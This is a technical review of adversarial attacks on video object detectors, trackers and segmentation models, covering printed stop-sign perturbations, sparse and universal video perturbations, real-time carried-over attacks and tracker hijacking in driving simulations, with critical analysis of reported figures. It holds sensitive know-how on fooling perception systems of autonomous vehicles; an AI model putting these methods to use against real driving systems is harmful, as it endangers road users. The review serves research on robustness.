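Lu and colleagues attacked YOLO with the fast gradient sign method, an iterative version of it, and L-BFGS. They pushed the whole output towards zero so that the detector would report nothing. For the fast gradient sign method, they allowed an L-infinity change of up to 51 grey levels, far more than most attacks use. They then printed the perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

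| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m | Detected at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres and had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. But YOLO detected only 28% of the unperturbed signs at 1.5 metres, so the attacks had few detections to suppress.

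The researchers also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it, recording two frames per second. YOLO rarely misclassified the perturbed signs. In one run it labelled a sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in all the others.

These tests show that a perturbation computed for one digital image tends to fail after printing and a change of distance. Lu and colleagues left open whether a perturbation could be computed to survive such changes. They also acknowledged that their attack was inefficient because it also targeted parts of the output unrelated to stop signs.

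Another group had made printed signs that fooled a classifier from many distances and angles. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that group's photographs and videos, and both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier had received the sign cropped and resized to 32×32 pixels, and close cropping removes most of the variation in scale. A detector must find its own box and rarely places it exactly, so the pattern appears at varying sizes and offsets within the box. Lu and colleagues wrote that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

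Two months later, three of the four researchers themselves produced adversarial examples that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, across video sequences and with physical objects (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). The digital versions needed large perturbations.

The other group, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, replied in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018). They moved and rotated the sign at random while computing the pattern, and minimised the highest stop-sign probability in any candidate box so that a lower-ranked box could not produce the detection instead. They tested a poster covering the whole sign and a pair of rectangular stickers, filming each from a starting distance of 30 feet until the sign left the picture. The figures are the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

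| Detector | Setting | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Indoors | 85.6% | 85.0% |
| YOLOv2 | Outdoors | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | Indoors | 85.9% | 58.9% |
| Faster R-CNN | Outdoors | 40.2% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues computed the patterns on YOLOv2 alone, so the Faster R-CNN results show how well the patterns transfer to another detector. Some of the misses may be normal errors, because they report no miss rate for an unaltered sign filmed in the same way. The patterns were printed, visible changes designed to pass for graffiti or odd lighting, with no limit on any pixel norm. Their success rates are not comparable with those of attacks that change each pixel value by a few grey levels.

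A majority vote over frames helps when the detector's miss rate is below one half and hurts when it is above. Suppose a detector misses the sign in 72.5% of frames, independently each time. A majority vote over nine frames would find the sign only 7% of the time, while a rule that needs just one detection in nine would find it 94% of the time. With Faster R-CNN's miss rate of 40.2%, the majority vote would succeed 73% of the time. These figures are only a rough guide, because neighbouring frames look alike and errors come in runs. But the vote that Lu and colleagues proposed would have made YOLOv2 miss the sign more often outdoors.

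### How the norm adds up over a clip

An attacker who can alter the video after the camera has recorded it avoids the problems of printing and distance, because the perturbation lands on the same pixel grid in every frame. There are three basic designs:

- Compute a new perturbation for every frame, which is usually the most damaging option and the slowest.
- Perturb only a few frames, and rely on the model to carry the error into the others.
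- Repeat one pattern, which can be a single array δ or a short loop of different arrays.

Carried-over perturbations, which start from the previous frame's result and change a little on each new frame, combine the first and third designs.

The size of a perturbation depends on whether the norm covers one frame or the whole clip. If the attacker adds the same δ to T frames, the sum of squared changes is T times as large, so

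L2 norm of the clip's perturbation = √(T × ‖δ‖₂²) = √T × ‖δ‖₂

Perturbing all 300 frames of a ten-second video at 30 frames per second, each by the same amount, multiplies the L2 norm for a single frame by √300 ≈ 17.3. Changing every value of a 416×416 colour frame by 8 grey levels gives an L2 norm of 22.6 on the 0–1 scale, and doing the same to 300 frames gives 391. The L-infinity norm stays at 8/255 however long the video lasts, because it measures only the largest single change.

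A per-frame budget and a whole-clip budget therefore mean different things. An L2 budget of 22.6 for the whole clip allows a change of 8 grey levels per value if the attacker uses it all on one frame, but only 0.46 if it is spread evenly over 300 frames. A change of 0.46 disappears when the video is rounded to whole grey levels. The table also shows a budget of the same size in the L2,1 norm, which sums the L2 norms of the separate frames.

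| Frames sharing the budget | Change per value, L2 budget | Change per value, L2,1 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 grey levels | 8 grey levels |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 16 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 300 | 0.46 | 0.027 |

A perturbation has a much larger L2,1 norm when it is spread over many frames than when it is concentrated in a few, and the first attack designed for video used this property.

### Perturbing a few frames

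Wei, Zhu and Su (2018), in *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, attacked action recognition, in which a classifier gives a whole clip one label such as "bench press". Their attack minimises

λ × Σₜ ‖δₜ‖₂ − log(1 − p)

where δₜ is the perturbation on frame t, p is the probability of the correct label and λ (lambda) sets the weight of the size term. This is a penalty method like those of Szegedy and of Carlini and Wagner, but with one fixed λ instead of a separate search for each input. An optional mask forces the perturbation to zero on chosen frames.

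A two-frame example shows why minimising the L2,1 norm favours perturbing only a few frames. Suppose the perturbations of the two frames have lengths a and b, and the attack succeeds when 2a + b reaches 10, so perturbing the first frame is twice as effective. The solution with the smallest L2 norm is a = 4 and b = 2, which uses both frames. Its L2,1 norm is 4 + 2 = 6. The smallest possible L2,1 norm is 5, reached at a = 5 and b = 0, which leaves the second frame unchanged.

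Wei and colleagues tested models in which a convolutional network extracts features from each frame and a recurrent network reads those features in order, carrying a memory from one frame to the next. They used 40-frame clips from UCF101, a dataset of 101 kinds of action, and used the mask to limit the perturbation to fewer and fewer frames at the start of the clip. The last column is the mean absolute change, apparently in grey levels and averaged over the perturbed frames.

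| Perturbed frames (of 40) | Clips misclassified | Mean change |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 0.07 |
| 8 | 100% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 91.8% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 59.7% | 1.93 |

Perturbing one frame was enough to change the label of most clips, but the change to that frame was about 28 times as large as the change to each frame when all 40 were perturbed. If the unit is grey levels, rounding would mostly remove the change of 0.07, so the result in the first row may not hold for a saved 8-bit video. Perturbing fewer frames also saves time. One optimisation step took 2.85 seconds for the full clip and 0.09 seconds for a single frame.

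When only the first eight frames were perturbed, the network continued to mislabel later, clean frames. This effect can fade. In one of the four examples that Wei and colleagues illustrate, the network labelled the last four frames correctly.

Once the mask had fixed which frames to perturb, the L2 norm gave higher success rates than the L2,1 norm, because the L2,1 norm also reduces the perturbation within those frames and leaves less to spread to the others. Wei and colleagues used the L2 norm for their transfer tests, in which they perturbed the first 20 frames. A universal version, computed on training videos, changed the label of 95.2% of test videos.

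They attribute the perturbation's spread across frames to the network's memory. When half the frames were perturbed, the attack succeeded on every clip against LSTM and GRU, two recurrent designs with long memories, on 95.2% against a simpler recurrent network, and on 87.3% against a network that averages the frames. The ranking fits their explanation, but the result for the averaging network also shows that an attack on half the frames hardly needs memory, since those frames can shift the average.

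A detector that processes each frame separately gives its normal output on a clean frame, even if earlier frames were perturbed. A sparse attack on such a detector hides objects only in the frames it changes, so attacks on these detectors usually perturb every frame.

### Patterns that repeat

Three later attacks on video classifiers perturb every frame with a short sequence of arrays that works on unseen videos. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor gave each frame one colour offset, the same for every pixel, so a 90-frame perturbation consists of only 270 numbers. Their loss combines a modified version of Carlini and Wagner's margin with two terms that penalise the size of the offsets and abrupt changes between frames.

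For single videos, the attack always fooled I3D, a widely used action classifier, with an average change of 1% of the pixel range. A universal perturbation needed a far larger change. Pony and colleagues compared the universal perturbation with random flicker, in which each offset takes either the lowest or the highest value in the optimised sequence.

| L-infinity budget | Random flicker | Universal flicker |
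|---|---|---|
| 5% of the range (13 grey levels) | 12.2% | 26.2% |
| 10% (26 grey levels) | 23.6% | 58.4% |
| 15% (38 grey levels) | 34.2% | 78.1% |
| 20% (51 grey levels) | 48.0% | 93.0% |

At the largest budget, random flicker alone fools the classifier on almost half the videos, so part of the 93% comes from strong flicker of any kind. A version trained with random time shifts, which can start on any frame, reached 83.1%. Pony and colleagues also produced the effect with a coloured light bulb in a real room. I3D takes 90 frames as input, so its output lagged behind the start and end of the attack.

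*Universal 3-Dimensional Perturbations for Black-Box Attacks on Video Recognition Systems* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents U3D, a 16-frame looping perturbation that changes each pixel value by at most 8 grey levels (an L-infinity limit). The loop is built from procedural noise, a computed texture used in graphics to make surfaces look natural, and is defined by only three or five parameters. A search adjusts these parameters to move a substitute model's internal features as far as possible from their values on the clean video, averaged over different starting frames.

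Xie and colleagues tuned the noise on one video classifier, C3D, and tested it on another, I3D, with UCF101 videos. The two versions of U3D succeeded on 80.4% and 82.9% of videos. Uniform random noise succeeded on only 1.7%, but U3D's procedural noise with random parameters succeeded on 40.3%. The texture alone thus accounts for about half of U3D's success. Unoptimised stripes and checkerboards had similarly worked on image classifiers.

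*Breaking Temporal Consistency* (Kim, Son and colleagues) computes a repeating perturbation without any video model. Its method, BTC-UAP, adds each array in the loop to the same ordinary image and treats the results as frames of a short fake video. It then adjusts the arrays to lower two similarities between the features that an image classifier extracts. The first is between each perturbed image and the original, and the second is between neighbouring perturbed images. Neighbouring frames in real video have very similar features, and lowering the second similarity reverses this. The method applies an L-infinity limit to every array.

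Using a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet, BTC-UAP reached an average success rate of 79.3% on six video classifiers. A universal version of an earlier attack, which, unlike BTC-UAP, doesn't make neighbouring frames less similar, reached 65.9%. The classifiers classified only 71.4% of clean videos correctly, so if the success rate includes videos they already misclassified, it would be about 29% without any attack.

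BTC-UAP's gain over the earlier attack probably comes largely from making neighbouring frames look unrelated. That would not help against a detector that never compares frames.

### A new perturbation for every frame

The direct way to attack a detector that treats each frame as a separate image is to attack each frame separately, but this is slow. Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) measured 9.3 seconds per image for DAG, the 2017 optimisation attack, in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*. At that speed, attacking a ten-second video at 30 frames per second would take about 46 minutes.

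Their own attack, Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), does the optimisation in advance. It trains a generator network that takes a clean frame and outputs a perturbed one, so each new frame needs only one pass through the generator. The training loss has four parts:

- A second network tries to tell perturbed frames from clean ones, and the generator learns to fool it.
- An L2 term keeps the perturbed frame close to the original.
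- DAG's loss makes the detector mislabel its proposals.
- A feature loss pulls two layers of the detector's backbone towards a fixed random pattern, mainly where the region proposals cluster.

The L2 term is a penalty with a fixed weight, so UEA does not strictly limit the size of the perturbation. Wei and colleagues rely on example images to judge the perturbations imperceptible and report no norm.

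The feature loss is meant to help the attack transfer between detectors. Faster R-CNN and SSD300 make their predictions in different ways, but the versions tested both use the VGG16 backbone. The researchers trained the generator against Faster R-CNN and tested it on both detectors, using Pascal VOC images and videos from ImageNet VID, a dataset of short clips covering 30 object classes.

| Test | Faster R-CNN mAP | SSD300 mAP | Time |
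|---|---|---|---|
| VOC images, clean | 0.70 | 0.68 | – |
| VOC images, DAG | 0.05 | 0.64 | 9.3 s |
| VOC images, UEA | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.01 s |
| VID videos, clean | 0.43 | 0.50 | – |
| VID videos, UEA | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.3 s |

UEA matched DAG on Faster R-CNN and did far more damage than DAG to SSD300. When Wei and colleagues removed the feature loss, the attack on SSD300 became much weaker. This is good evidence that the feature loss helps the attack transfer between detectors that share a backbone design, but it does not show how well UEA would work against a detector with a different backbone.

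The two timings are inconsistent. At 0.01 seconds per frame, the generator could process 100 frames per second, fast enough for live video. The time listed for the video test is 0.3 seconds. If that is also per frame, the attack would process only about three frames per second, too slow for live video, though it could still perturb the ten-second clip in 90 seconds.

Both detectors in the video test ran on every frame. Many faster systems detect objects only in selected key frames and use motion to update the boxes in the frames between them. Wei and colleagues argue that UEA would also fool these systems, since they depend on the same image detectors, but did not test any. If Wei and colleagues are right, an attacker would need to perturb only the key frames, and the false results would spread to the rest.

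### How soon an attack works and how long it lasts

Models that track a chosen object carry information from frame to frame. In video object segmentation, a user marks an object in the first frame with a mask, point or box, and the model outlines it in every later frame. The model stores features of earlier frames in a memory bank and compares each new frame with them. *Attack-Inference Aligned Universal Adversarial Attacks on Video Object Segmentation* (Shen, Liu and Ding, 2026) presented AUV, which adds one universal perturbation δ to every frame within an L-infinity limit of 10/255.

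Earlier attacks on these models mostly tried to make the predicted mask empty. Shen and colleagues found that traces of the object can survive in the values behind an empty mask. The model stores those traces and may use them to find the object again. AUV attacks the memory directly, in two stages:

1. On the first frame, it makes the stored features resemble those the model would store if there were no object.
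2. On later frames, it flattens the features that result from comparing the frame with memory, so that no position stands out.

The main target was SAM3, a segmentation model from Meta. The usual score on the DAVIS17 benchmark averages mask overlap and outline accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. When SAM3 was given a mask for the first frame, AUV lowered this score from 92.2 to 8.4. UAP-SAM2, the strongest earlier attack, lowered it to 55.4 with the same budget and training data.

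AUV depends strongly on its perturbation budget. The DAVIS17 score was 12.3 at 8/255, 18.1 at 6/255 and 55.6 at 4/255. On MOSEv2, a harder benchmark, the score was lowest at the smallest budget, with 21.0 at 4/255 and 24.6 at 10/255. Any perturbation within 4/255 is also within 10/255, so the search at 10/255 must have missed a better solution.

SAM3 also accepts a phrase such as "white car" and must then detect every matching object before tracking it, so this test is the closest to object detection. On one set of videos, detection accuracy fell from 44.7 to 1.2, while the accuracy of linking detections over time fell only from 83.2 to 64.3. The attack therefore worked mainly by preventing detection, even though Shen and colleagues had computed δ with masks rather than phrases.

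AUV needs white-box access while computing δ. Shen and colleagues applied the method to other models, lowering the DAVIS17 score of one version of SAM2 from 89.0 to 12.1, but they optimised δ on each model.

**Measuring time.** An average score doesn't reveal whether an attack works at once or only near the end. Shen and colleagues therefore count the frames in which the model scores above 0.3 (on a scale from 0 to 1) without an attack, and call a frame collapsed if the attack at least halves its score. They define three measures:

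- Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame, as a share of the counted frames. If no frame collapses, it is 100%.
- Coverage is the share of counted frames that collapse.
- Delayed coverage is the same share for an attack that starts partway through, measured from that point on.

These are the results on DAVIS17 with a mask in the first frame. All the attacks had a limit of 10/255.

| Attack | Latency | Coverage | Coverage when starting at frame 20 |
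|---|---|---|---|
| SegPGD | 53.7% | 36.5% | 45.7% |
| DarkSAM | 58.3% | 33.5% | 41.6% |
| UAP-SAM2 | 52.5% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
| AUV | 5.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |

In a clip with 100 counted frames, a latency of 5.5% corresponds to a collapse at about the fifth or sixth frame. The same average could also arise if nearly every object vanished in the first frame and a few never did, because each failure counts as 100%. Likewise, UAP-SAM2's 52.5% could arise because it works early on some videos and fails on others, not because it typically takes half a video to work.

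Latency and coverage together show how often the model recovers. If every frame after the first collapse collapsed too, their sum would be about 100%. For AUV the sum is 94.7%, so after the object first disappeared, it was lost in roughly 94% of the remaining frames, compared with about 76% for UAP-SAM2. AUV's larger advantage is thus in making the first collapse happen early, or at all.

AUV's advantage also depends on how the user marks the object. With a single point instead of a mask, UAP-SAM2 had a latency of 10.4% and a coverage of 85.1%, close to AUV's 2.2% and 90.3%. A full mask gives the model a much better record of the object, and the older attacks seldom succeeded when the user gave one.

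An attacker can start AUV partway through a video. Its delayed coverage is almost as high as its ordinary coverage, even though the model has stored 19 clean frames by the time the attack begins. The second stage of the optimisation explains this. When the attack started at frame 20, a perturbation optimised only on first frames reached 68.5% coverage, while one optimised only on later frames reached 87.8%.

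Coverage measures how long the attack works while δ stays on every frame, not how long its effect lasts after δ is removed. Shen and colleagues came closest to testing the latter when they perturbed only the first frame. SAM3's score on DAVIS17 still fell from 92.2 to 23.3, because the model's memory carried the effect into the later, clean frames. In a 64-frame clip, this attack has one eighth of the L2 norm of one that perturbs every frame.

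## Perturbations carried from frame to frame in real time, 2019–2026

A single gradient step against YOLO takes about as long as the gap between frames in live video, so an ordinary image attack, which takes ten or fifty steps, is too slow to run on every frame. A carried-over perturbation spreads those steps over many frames, which relies on neighbouring frames looking alike. Unlike a universal perturbation, it can adapt as the scene changes.

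### One gradient step per frame

For each new frame xₜ, the basic method works as follows:

1. Add the previous perturbation δₜ₋₁ to the frame.
2. Compute the gradient of the attack's loss at xₜ + δₜ₋₁.
3. Move every value of the perturbation by a step α, up or down according to the sign of the gradient.
4. Project the result back within the budget. This gives δₜ.

The projection determines how long the contributions of old frames last. Suppose a perturbation has only two values, the budget is 8 grey levels, and earlier frames have produced (8, 0). The next two frames each add 6 to the second value only.

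| | L-infinity budget of 8 | L2 budget of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (8, 0) | (8, 0) |
| After one frame | (8, 6) | (6.4, 4.8) |
| After two frames | (8, 8) | (4.1, 6.9) |

L-infinity clipping leaves the first value unchanged, while L2 rescaling shrinks the contributions of earlier frames whenever a step exceeds the budget. If δ is already at its L2 limit ε and the new step has length s at right angles to it, rescaling multiplies the old pattern by ε / √(ε² + s²). An old contribution then halves in about 139 frames if each step is a tenth as long as the budget, and in about six if each step is half as long.

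Clipping limits the influence of past frames in a different way, by stopping values from accumulating beyond a fixed limit. With a limit of ±8 and a step of 2, eight steps in the opposite direction take a value from +8 to −8, whether a hundred frames have pushed it upwards or it has only just reached the limit.

Some attacks also shrink the step over time, multiplying α by a decay factor k after every frame. The furthest a value can ever move is then

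α + αk + αk² + … = α / (1 − k)

| Decay k | Furthest total movement | Smallest first step that can reach 8 grey levels | Frames until the step halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10α | 0.8 | 7 |
| 0.98 | 50α | 0.16 | 34 |
| 0.99 | 100α | 0.08 | 69 |
| 1 (no decay) | unlimited | any | never |

Decay lets the perturbation settle but eventually stops it from adapting. With a first step of 2 and k = 0.99, a value can move 200 grey levels in total, but after 252 frames it can move less than 16 more, so it can no longer cross from one limit to the other. From then on, the perturbation increasingly resembles a universal one computed on the start of the video.

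### SPARK, a forerunner in single-object tracking

*SPARK* (Guo, Xie and colleagues, 2019) attacks single-object trackers by carrying perturbations forward from frame to frame. Such a tracker compares an image of the object from the first frame with a search region in each later frame and picks the candidate box with the highest score. An untargeted attack makes the tracker choose a box that doesn't overlap the correct one, while a targeted attack makes the chosen box follow a path set by the attacker. The loss is a margin between two scores, much like Carlini and Wagner's.

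Guo and colleagues first attacked every frame separately, using ten steps of an iterative sign method. This kept the tracker within 20 pixels of the false path in 69.6% of frames but took 326 milliseconds per frame. They then attacked about one frame in ten and reused each perturbation until the next attacked frame. The success rate was 17.8% when they picked the frames at random and 53.7% when they picked them at regular intervals. They take this difference as a sign that perturbations transfer across about ten neighbouring frames. But their results list 0.95 steps per frame for the random version and 4.6 for the regular one, so the regular version apparently used almost five times as much computation.

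SPARK starts afresh on every 30th frame, with ten steps. On each of the next 29 frames, it uses two steps to add a small increment to the previous perturbation. This makes 68 steps per 30-frame cycle, an average of 2.27 per frame. A small penalty on the L2,1 norm of the increments pushes most of them towards zero. Each step moves a value by 0.3 (apparently in grey levels) and ends with clipping, so no value can move more than 68 × 0.3 = 20.4 between restarts. When Guo and colleagues varied the number of earlier increments that SPARK kept, from 5 to 30, a longer history raised both the success rate and the size of the perturbation, though the size grew at a slowing rate.

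They also ran the iterative sign method with SPARK's schedule of steps, but started it from zero on every frame. These results are for targeted attacks on OTB100, a set of 100 tracking videos. Size is the mean absolute change per value.

| Tracker's backbone | Success, starting from zero | Size | Success, SPARK | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 38.8% | 2.14 | 74.6% | 1.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | 30.3% | 1.06 | 51.4% | 1.65 |
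| ResNet-50 | 17.1% | 1.09 | 23.8% | 1.70 |

On AlexNet, SPARK succeeded almost twice as often as the other method with a smaller perturbation, which is strong evidence for carrying perturbations forward. Elsewhere the paper gives SPARK's success rate in this test as 78.9%. On the two deeper backbones, SPARK's perturbations were more than 50% larger than the other method's, which may explain part of its advantage there.

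SPARK took 41 milliseconds per frame (about 24 frames per second) on the AlexNet tracker and 156 milliseconds (about 6 frames per second) on the ResNet-50 tracker. Guo and colleagues propose computing perturbations on AlexNet and using them against the larger trackers, which would keep the attack near real time. In their own transfer tests, however, perturbations computed on AlexNet lowered the ResNet-50 tracker's precision by only 2.0 points, compared with 29.8 points for those computed on ResNet-50 itself.

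Some trackers update their picture of the object from their own results, so one wrong result can corrupt later ones. The ResNet-50 tracker lost 37.1 points with such updates and 29.8 without them.

### False objects in live video

Wu, Yunas and colleagues applied the idea to object detectors in *Adversarial Detection* (2022). Their attack makes YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 report objects in a chosen region of the image, which they call an overlay. It perturbs only that region and maximises the sum of objectness times class probability over all candidate boxes.

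The main tests used an L-infinity limit of 8 grey levels and a step of 2. A 64×64 overlay covers 2.4% of a 416×416 image, and its L2 norm can be at most 3.5 on the 0–1 scale, compared with 22.6 for the same change across the whole image. On the 5,823 validation images of Pascal VOC 2012, one step took 41 milliseconds. These are the average numbers of steps needed to produce one, three and five false boxes:

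| Overlay | One box | Three boxes | Five boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 7.47 steps (306 ms) | 12.03 (493 ms) | 13.62 (558 ms) |
| 128×128 | 4.40 steps (180 ms) | 7.64 (313 ms) | 10.20 (418 ms) |

Each step of the attack takes the same time for either overlay because it computes the gradient over the whole image. Overlays of 32×32 pixels often failed, and those smaller than 16×16 always failed.

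All these figures are for still images. If a step on a new frame helped as much as another step on the same image, an attack that takes one step per frame would produce its first false box after seven or eight frames. Movement in the scene should slow the attack, but Wu and colleagues support the reuse of overlays with a demonstration video rather than step counts.

Their printed algorithm also has a flaw when an attack takes several steps per frame: each step adds the current overlay to the image without removing the previous one. If followed literally, starting from an overlay of zero, it would change some values by up to 36 grey levels by the seventh step, far beyond the limit of 8. Attacks with one step per frame avoid this problem because each new frame has no previous overlay to remove.

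Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *A Man-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems* (the earlier title of their *Human-in-the-Middle* paper), extended the attack to the whole image and added the perturbation between the camera and the detector. With one step per frame, their carried-over attack ran at 12.44 frames per second, fast enough for their 10-frame-per-second test videos. With a 30-frame-per-second camera, it could update δ on only about two frames in five and would have to reuse the old δ on the rest.

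### The case against mAP

Both 2022 papers reject mAP as a measure of attacks like these. It requires boxes drawn by people, which live video doesn't have. It also falls to about zero whether an attack hides every object or fabricates hundreds, although these are opposite goals. And it mixes the effect of the attack with the detector's own mistakes:

attacked output − truth = (attacked output − clean output) + (clean output − truth)

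The mixing matters least, since a paper can report mAP with and without the attack, and most do. A more serious problem is that mAP stops being informative once it reaches zero. Wu and colleagues found that without decay the false boxes kept moving from one step to the next while mAP stayed at zero. That movement matters in video because a tracker tends to ignore boxes that don't stay put.

They also argue that mAP ignores confidence, since a false dog scored at 60% and one scored at 99% both give an mAP of zero. This holds only when the detector finds no real dog. If it finds the one real dog with a score of 0.90 and also reports 100 false ones at 0.60, the real one ranks first and average precision is still 100%. If the false ones score 0.99, the real one ranks 101st and average precision drops to about 1%. So mAP depends on confidence, but it can stay at 100% despite many false boxes,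 which is a stronger objection than the one in the paper.

Wu and colleagues propose three measures that need no labels: the number of boxes left after NMS, the average change in the boxes' confidence scores before they are converted to probabilities, and the share of boxes that stay the same. The last is easy to misread when attacked frames are compared with clean ones. If two real boxes survive among 346, the share is only 0.6%, even if the attack hid no objects.

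### Is the comparison with TOG fair?

Wu and colleagues used these measures to compare a universal version of their attack with TOG, the universal attack of Chow and colleagues. They recorded 30 seconds of driving, or 300 frames, on each of seven maps in the CARLA driving simulator. They computed both perturbations on Map 1 with an L-infinity limit of 8. The loss in their attack divides the sum of box scores by a term for box size, so it favours many small boxes. They used a decay of 0.98 for their attack and none for TOG. The decay applies once per pass through the 300 frames rather than after each frame, so a value in the perturbation can move 300 times as far as α / (1 − k).

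| Map | Boxes per frame, Wu, 1 pass | Wu, 100 passes | TOG, 100 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 165.8 | 346.0 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 63.5 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 24.8 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 32.3 | 100.5 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 12.8 | 66.8 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 6.3 | 35.2 | 0.7 |

The perturbation also produced boxes on unseen maps, but at most 29% as many as on Map 1, the training map. On Maps 2 and 5, it produced almost none after one training pass and more than 60 after a hundred, so longer training did not simply overfit it to Map 1.

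The table is a poor test of TOG. It counts boxes, but Chow and colleagues designed their universal attack to make objects vanish, so a low count would normally mean success. *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens* also describes a fabrication version, and Wu and colleagues probably used it, because TOG raised the average confidence on every map. If so, counting boxes is reasonable, but the two attacks being compared still differ in their loss, starting point and decay.

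Wu and colleagues' tests on single images suggest that decay matters most. With a decay of 0.90, TOG's loss converged quickly and beat one of their two losses, and they concluded that no loss was clearly superior. In the universal test, TOG did no better with more training, going from 3.9 boxes on the training map after one pass to 2.7 after a hundred. Its step size was probably unsuitable. The comparison doesn't include a run of TOG with decay, which would show how much of the gap comes from the loss.

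Box counts also magnify the difference between the two attacks. On the training map, Wu and colleagues' attack raised the average confidence, measured before conversion to a probability, by 7.10, while TOG raised it by 2.66. For a candidate box with an objectness of 0.1%, the first increase gives 55% and the second gives 1.4%, so only the first produces a detection at a threshold of 50%. A less than threefold difference in the confidence increase therefore becomes a 128-fold difference in the number of boxes.

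TOG may be weak at fabricating chosen objects with universal perturbations. *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection* (2022) tested such perturbations, and in one set of tests TOG averaged 67.6 on Faster R-CNN but only 0.7 on YOLOv5.

### Why three frames may not fool a tracker

A driving system rarely acts on the detections from a single frame. In tracking-by-detection, a detector finds boxes in each frame and a tracker links them across frames into one track per object. A Kalman filter uses each object's past position and speed to predict where it should appear next, and a matching step assigns the new boxes to these predictions.

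Two thresholds protect the tracks from detection errors. The tracker creates a new track only after detecting an object in H frames, and deletes an old one only after R frames without a match. *Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used recommended values of H = 6 and R = 60 for video at 30 frames per second. At these values, a false object must last a fifth of a second before the tracker creates a track for it, and a real object must go unmatched for two seconds before the tracker deletes its track.

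Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only hides an object needs a success rate above 98% per frame, because one detection in 60 frames is enough to maintain the track. Even that rate may be too low. If the attack succeeds independently in each frame, the chance of 60 successes in a row is only 30% at a 98% success rate and 55% at 99%.

They tested this on 20 driving clips with YOLOv3, perturbing a patch on the back of a vehicle with no limit on the perturbation's norm. They counted an attack as successful if, once it stopped, the tracker could no longer match the vehicle to an existing track. An attack that only hid the vehicle from the detector for three frames succeeded at most about 25% of the time. It succeeded in those cases because the car carrying the camera changed direction while the vehicle was hidden, so the vehicle reappeared away from its predicted position.

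Tracker hijacking succeeded nearly 100% of the time with three frames. It hides the real box and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track. The Kalman filter then estimates a false speed and moves the track away from the vehicle. After the attack stops, the false track can persist for up to R frames, while the tracker needs H frames to create a new track for the real vehicle. With only 20 clips, even a perfect result is compatible with a true success rate of about 86%, but the gap between tracker hijacking and the other attack is far too large to be chance.

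### Three hundred frames of carried-over perturbation

In *Adversarial Tracking*, Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026) found that attacking the detector alone can ruin tracking. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Practical Adversarial Attacks against Deep Learning Models* (2024), had already reported a significant loss of tracking accuracy. The 2026 study paired YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 with four trackers (SORT, Deep SORT, Strong SORT and OC-SORT) on seven CARLA maps. The attack took one step per frame for 300 frames on each map, with an L-infinity limit of 8 and a decay of 0.99. Wu, Chan and colleagues call the attack image-specific, but the perturbation δ carries over from frame to frame.

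The study relies on two main measures of tracking. Multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) is

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false boxes + identity switches) / real objects

with each quantity summed over all frames. An identity switch occurs when a tracked object receives a new identity. MOTA has no lower limit, because the number of false boxes has none.

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA) gives equal weight to finding objects and to keeping their identities. *HOTA* (2020) introduced it because older measures emphasise one at the expense of the other. At each overlap threshold,

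HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. Association accuracy measures how well each predicted track matches a single real one over time. *In Pursuit of Many* (2022) explains that the final score is averaged over 19 overlap thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95.

With YOLOv3, the attack lowered HOTA from 53–56% to 15–17%, depending on the tracker. With YOLOv4, HOTA fell to 25–27%. YOLOv4 produced fewer but larger false boxes, and Wu and colleagues say this is why the attack affected it less. The lowest MOTA was −772.6%, which means 8.7 errors for every real object. A real object can be missed only once per frame, so at least 7.7 of those errors were false boxes or identity switches.

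A tracker can get a low HOTA score even if it still follows all the real vehicles. If it found every vehicle and kept every identity, but also reported 8.7 false boxes per vehicle, association accuracy would be 100%, detection accuracy would be 1/9.7 ≈ 10%, and HOTA would be √0.10 ≈ 32%. False boxes alone could therefore account for much of the fall in HOTA. Separate detection and association scores would show how much, but Wu and colleagues report only the combined score.

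This largely reconciles the study with Jia and colleagues' result. The 25% figure is for hiding one vehicle for three frames, and trackers are built to bridge gaps of that length. The 2026 attack lasted five times as long as R and fifty times as long as H, and it added objects instead of hiding them. A false box that stays in place for six frames passes the tracker's check just as a real vehicle does. Carrying δ forward probably helps, because a slowly changing perturbation should produce slow-moving false boxes. The measures also differ. If the target kept its track among a hundred false ones, Jia and colleagues would record a failed attack, but HOTA and MOTA would both fall sharply.

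The first frames of each video were barely affected because δ starts at zero and takes only one step per frame. With a decay of 0.99, a value in δ needs at least five frames to reach the limit of 8 if the first step is 2, and about 160 if it is 0.1. False boxes are rare until then, and the tracker also waits before accepting them. Wu and colleagues suggest taking more steps per frame, but this would make a live attack slower.

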